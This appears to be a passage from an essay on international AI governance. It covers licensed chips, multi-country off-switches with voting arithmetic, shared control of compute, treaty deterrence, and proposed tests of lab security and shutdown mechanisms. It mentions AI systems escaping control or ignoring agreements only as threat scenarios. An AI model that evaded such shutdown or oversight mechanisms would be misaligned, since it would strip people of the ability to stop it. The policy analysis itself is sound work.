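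AI chips that run only with a valid operating license might make that possible. Axios also describes a 2024 proposal for such chips from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. An owner could defeat a shutdown command by blocking the signal, but that would not stop a license from expiring. The chips would strengthen an American monopoly if Washington alone could renew the licenses. But if Washington and Beijing both had to approve each renewal for the largest datacenters, each could stop the other's project, and neither could quietly restart its own.

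When many countries are involved, the level of risk a project can run depends heavily on how many of them it takes to use the switch. Suppose the highest chances of losing control that ten countries would accept are 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 12, 15, 15 and 20 percent. If any one of them can stop a project, no project with a risk above 1 percent can go ahead. If it takes three, the limit is 4 percent, and if it takes six, the limit is 10 percent.

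A sensitive switch is also easier to trigger by mistake. If each country has an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of a mistaken shutdown is about 40 percent if one country can trigger it and about 1 percent if three must agree. In practice, false alarms would not be independent, since countries might read the same faulty report. Still, requiring a few votes could prevent most mistaken shutdowns while keeping a fairly strict limit on risk.

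If any one rival can use the switch alone, the arrangement is still mutual sabotage deterrence, with an agreed and less violent means of sabotage. A switch that needs a majority vote is closer to arms control, because a state can't use it to stop a rival on its own. The two can coexist, since a country outvoted on the joint switch might still have hackers and missiles, and the possibility that it would use them could encourage the others to take its objections seriously.

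### Multi-state control of computing power

Some proposals would place most of the world's advanced chips under an international organization, in a few closely watched locations. The organization could withhold its best models from a country that broke the rules, then cut the country's computing power if the violations continued. A minority of members could pause development even if the organization wanted to proceed. As a last resort, individual states could attack the facilities, which would be built far from cities.

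This would help with cases that a rival's threat does not address. Members could stop an unsafe joint project. A ruler trying to seize power at home might lose access to computers held abroad, which would hinder him only if the AI he needed could not run on the computers he already had. The organization could also refuse to release a model useful to terrorists. It would do little about models that people had already downloaded, and it could switch off an escaped AI only on chips it controlled.

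But these gains come from licensing, monitoring, shared ownership and control over releases, which Tinbergen would count as additional instruments. The sabotage threat mostly enforces those instruments and prevents the organization itself from becoming a monopoly. It might also persuade governments to join, although those that joined under threat would have a reason to cheat.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates a world of sabotage threats as medium in risk of loss of control, low in misuse risk, high in war risk and medium in risk of harmful lock-in, such as a permanent authoritarian regime. The low misuse rating depends on keeping AI capabilities low everywhere, which MAIM does not aim to do. The paper rates an internationally enforced halt as low in all these risks except lock-in, which stays at medium. These ratings come from researchers who favor a halt. They hope that turning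 threats into an agreement would reduce the risks of war and loss of control, but they do not expect it to solve the problem of who holds power.

Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, would also use deterrence to enforce AI treaties. He proposes a public agreement to punish any state that breaks a treaty, with a penalty larger than the state's gain. The penalty must exceed the gain because punishment is uncertain. If breaking the treaty brings a gain of 100 and the chance of punishment is 50%, the penalty must exceed 200 for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain.

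Such an agreement would be hard to enforce against a state that already had a superintelligence. Manheim answers that the future AI could also learn from the agreement how to remedy the violation that created it. If the AI shared human values closely enough to honor the agreement, it might deny its own makers the advantage they sought. This could discourage a state from breaking the agreement in the hope of getting a well-behaved superintelligence. But a state willing to break the agreement might also train its AI to ignore it, and an AI outside human control might not honor it. In either case, this is deterrence by later punishment and doesn't require anyone to sabotage a project.

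### Evidence that would settle the disputes

As laboratories automate more of their research, it will become clearer whether recursion is a shared cause. Recursion is a plausible route to monopoly if the most automated laboratory pulls steadily further ahead of its competitors. That route is less plausible if competitors stay only a few months behind in capability even as AI does most of the work, and the case for stopping recursion would then rest more on loss of control. Several dangerous escapes by AI systems that were not designing their successors would show that the red line comes too late to prevent some accidents.

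One could find out which fear motivates the threat of sabotage by comparing how governments respond to projects that differ in safety but not in ownership. If Beijing objected as strongly to a carefully supervised American recursion as to a careless one, fear of a monopoly would be its main motive. An American ally that pressured a careless project but tolerated a careful one would be acting on fear of losing control of the AI. Private planning documents would be better evidence than speeches, since a government that fears a monopoly has good reason to talk about safety.

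The willingness to attack is harder to observe. By Delaney's standard of a six-month delay, a few minor intrusions would be weak evidence. Years without an attack would be ambiguous too, because they could mean the threat was working or that nobody took superintelligence seriously. The most informative event would be an early, limited act of sabotage that the victim discovered. It would support MAIM if the victim then slowed down and asked for talks, and the critics if the victim moved the project underground or struck back.

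Governments could test the security question without waiting for a crisis. One team of hackers could attack a laboratory using only the methods available to criminals, while another used everything a major intelligence agency has. If the first team failed to steal the weights and the second managed to spoil a test run, a usable middle level of security would exist for now. Governments would have to repeat the test after the laboratory had fixed the weaknesses the teams found. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the possibility that states will eventually run out of ways to sabotage each other. If the second team did worse each time, that would be evidence that this was happening.

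To test an off-switch, inspectors would need to shut down a working datacenter while its own engineers try to keep it running. They would also need to estimate how many of a country's chips the switch doesn't cover, since a perfect switch on 60 percent of them might only move a forbidden project to the other 40 percent. A joint project would need another test, in which a few members order a halt that the rest oppose. If the computers stayed on, the members who ordered the halt would still have to rely on sabotage.
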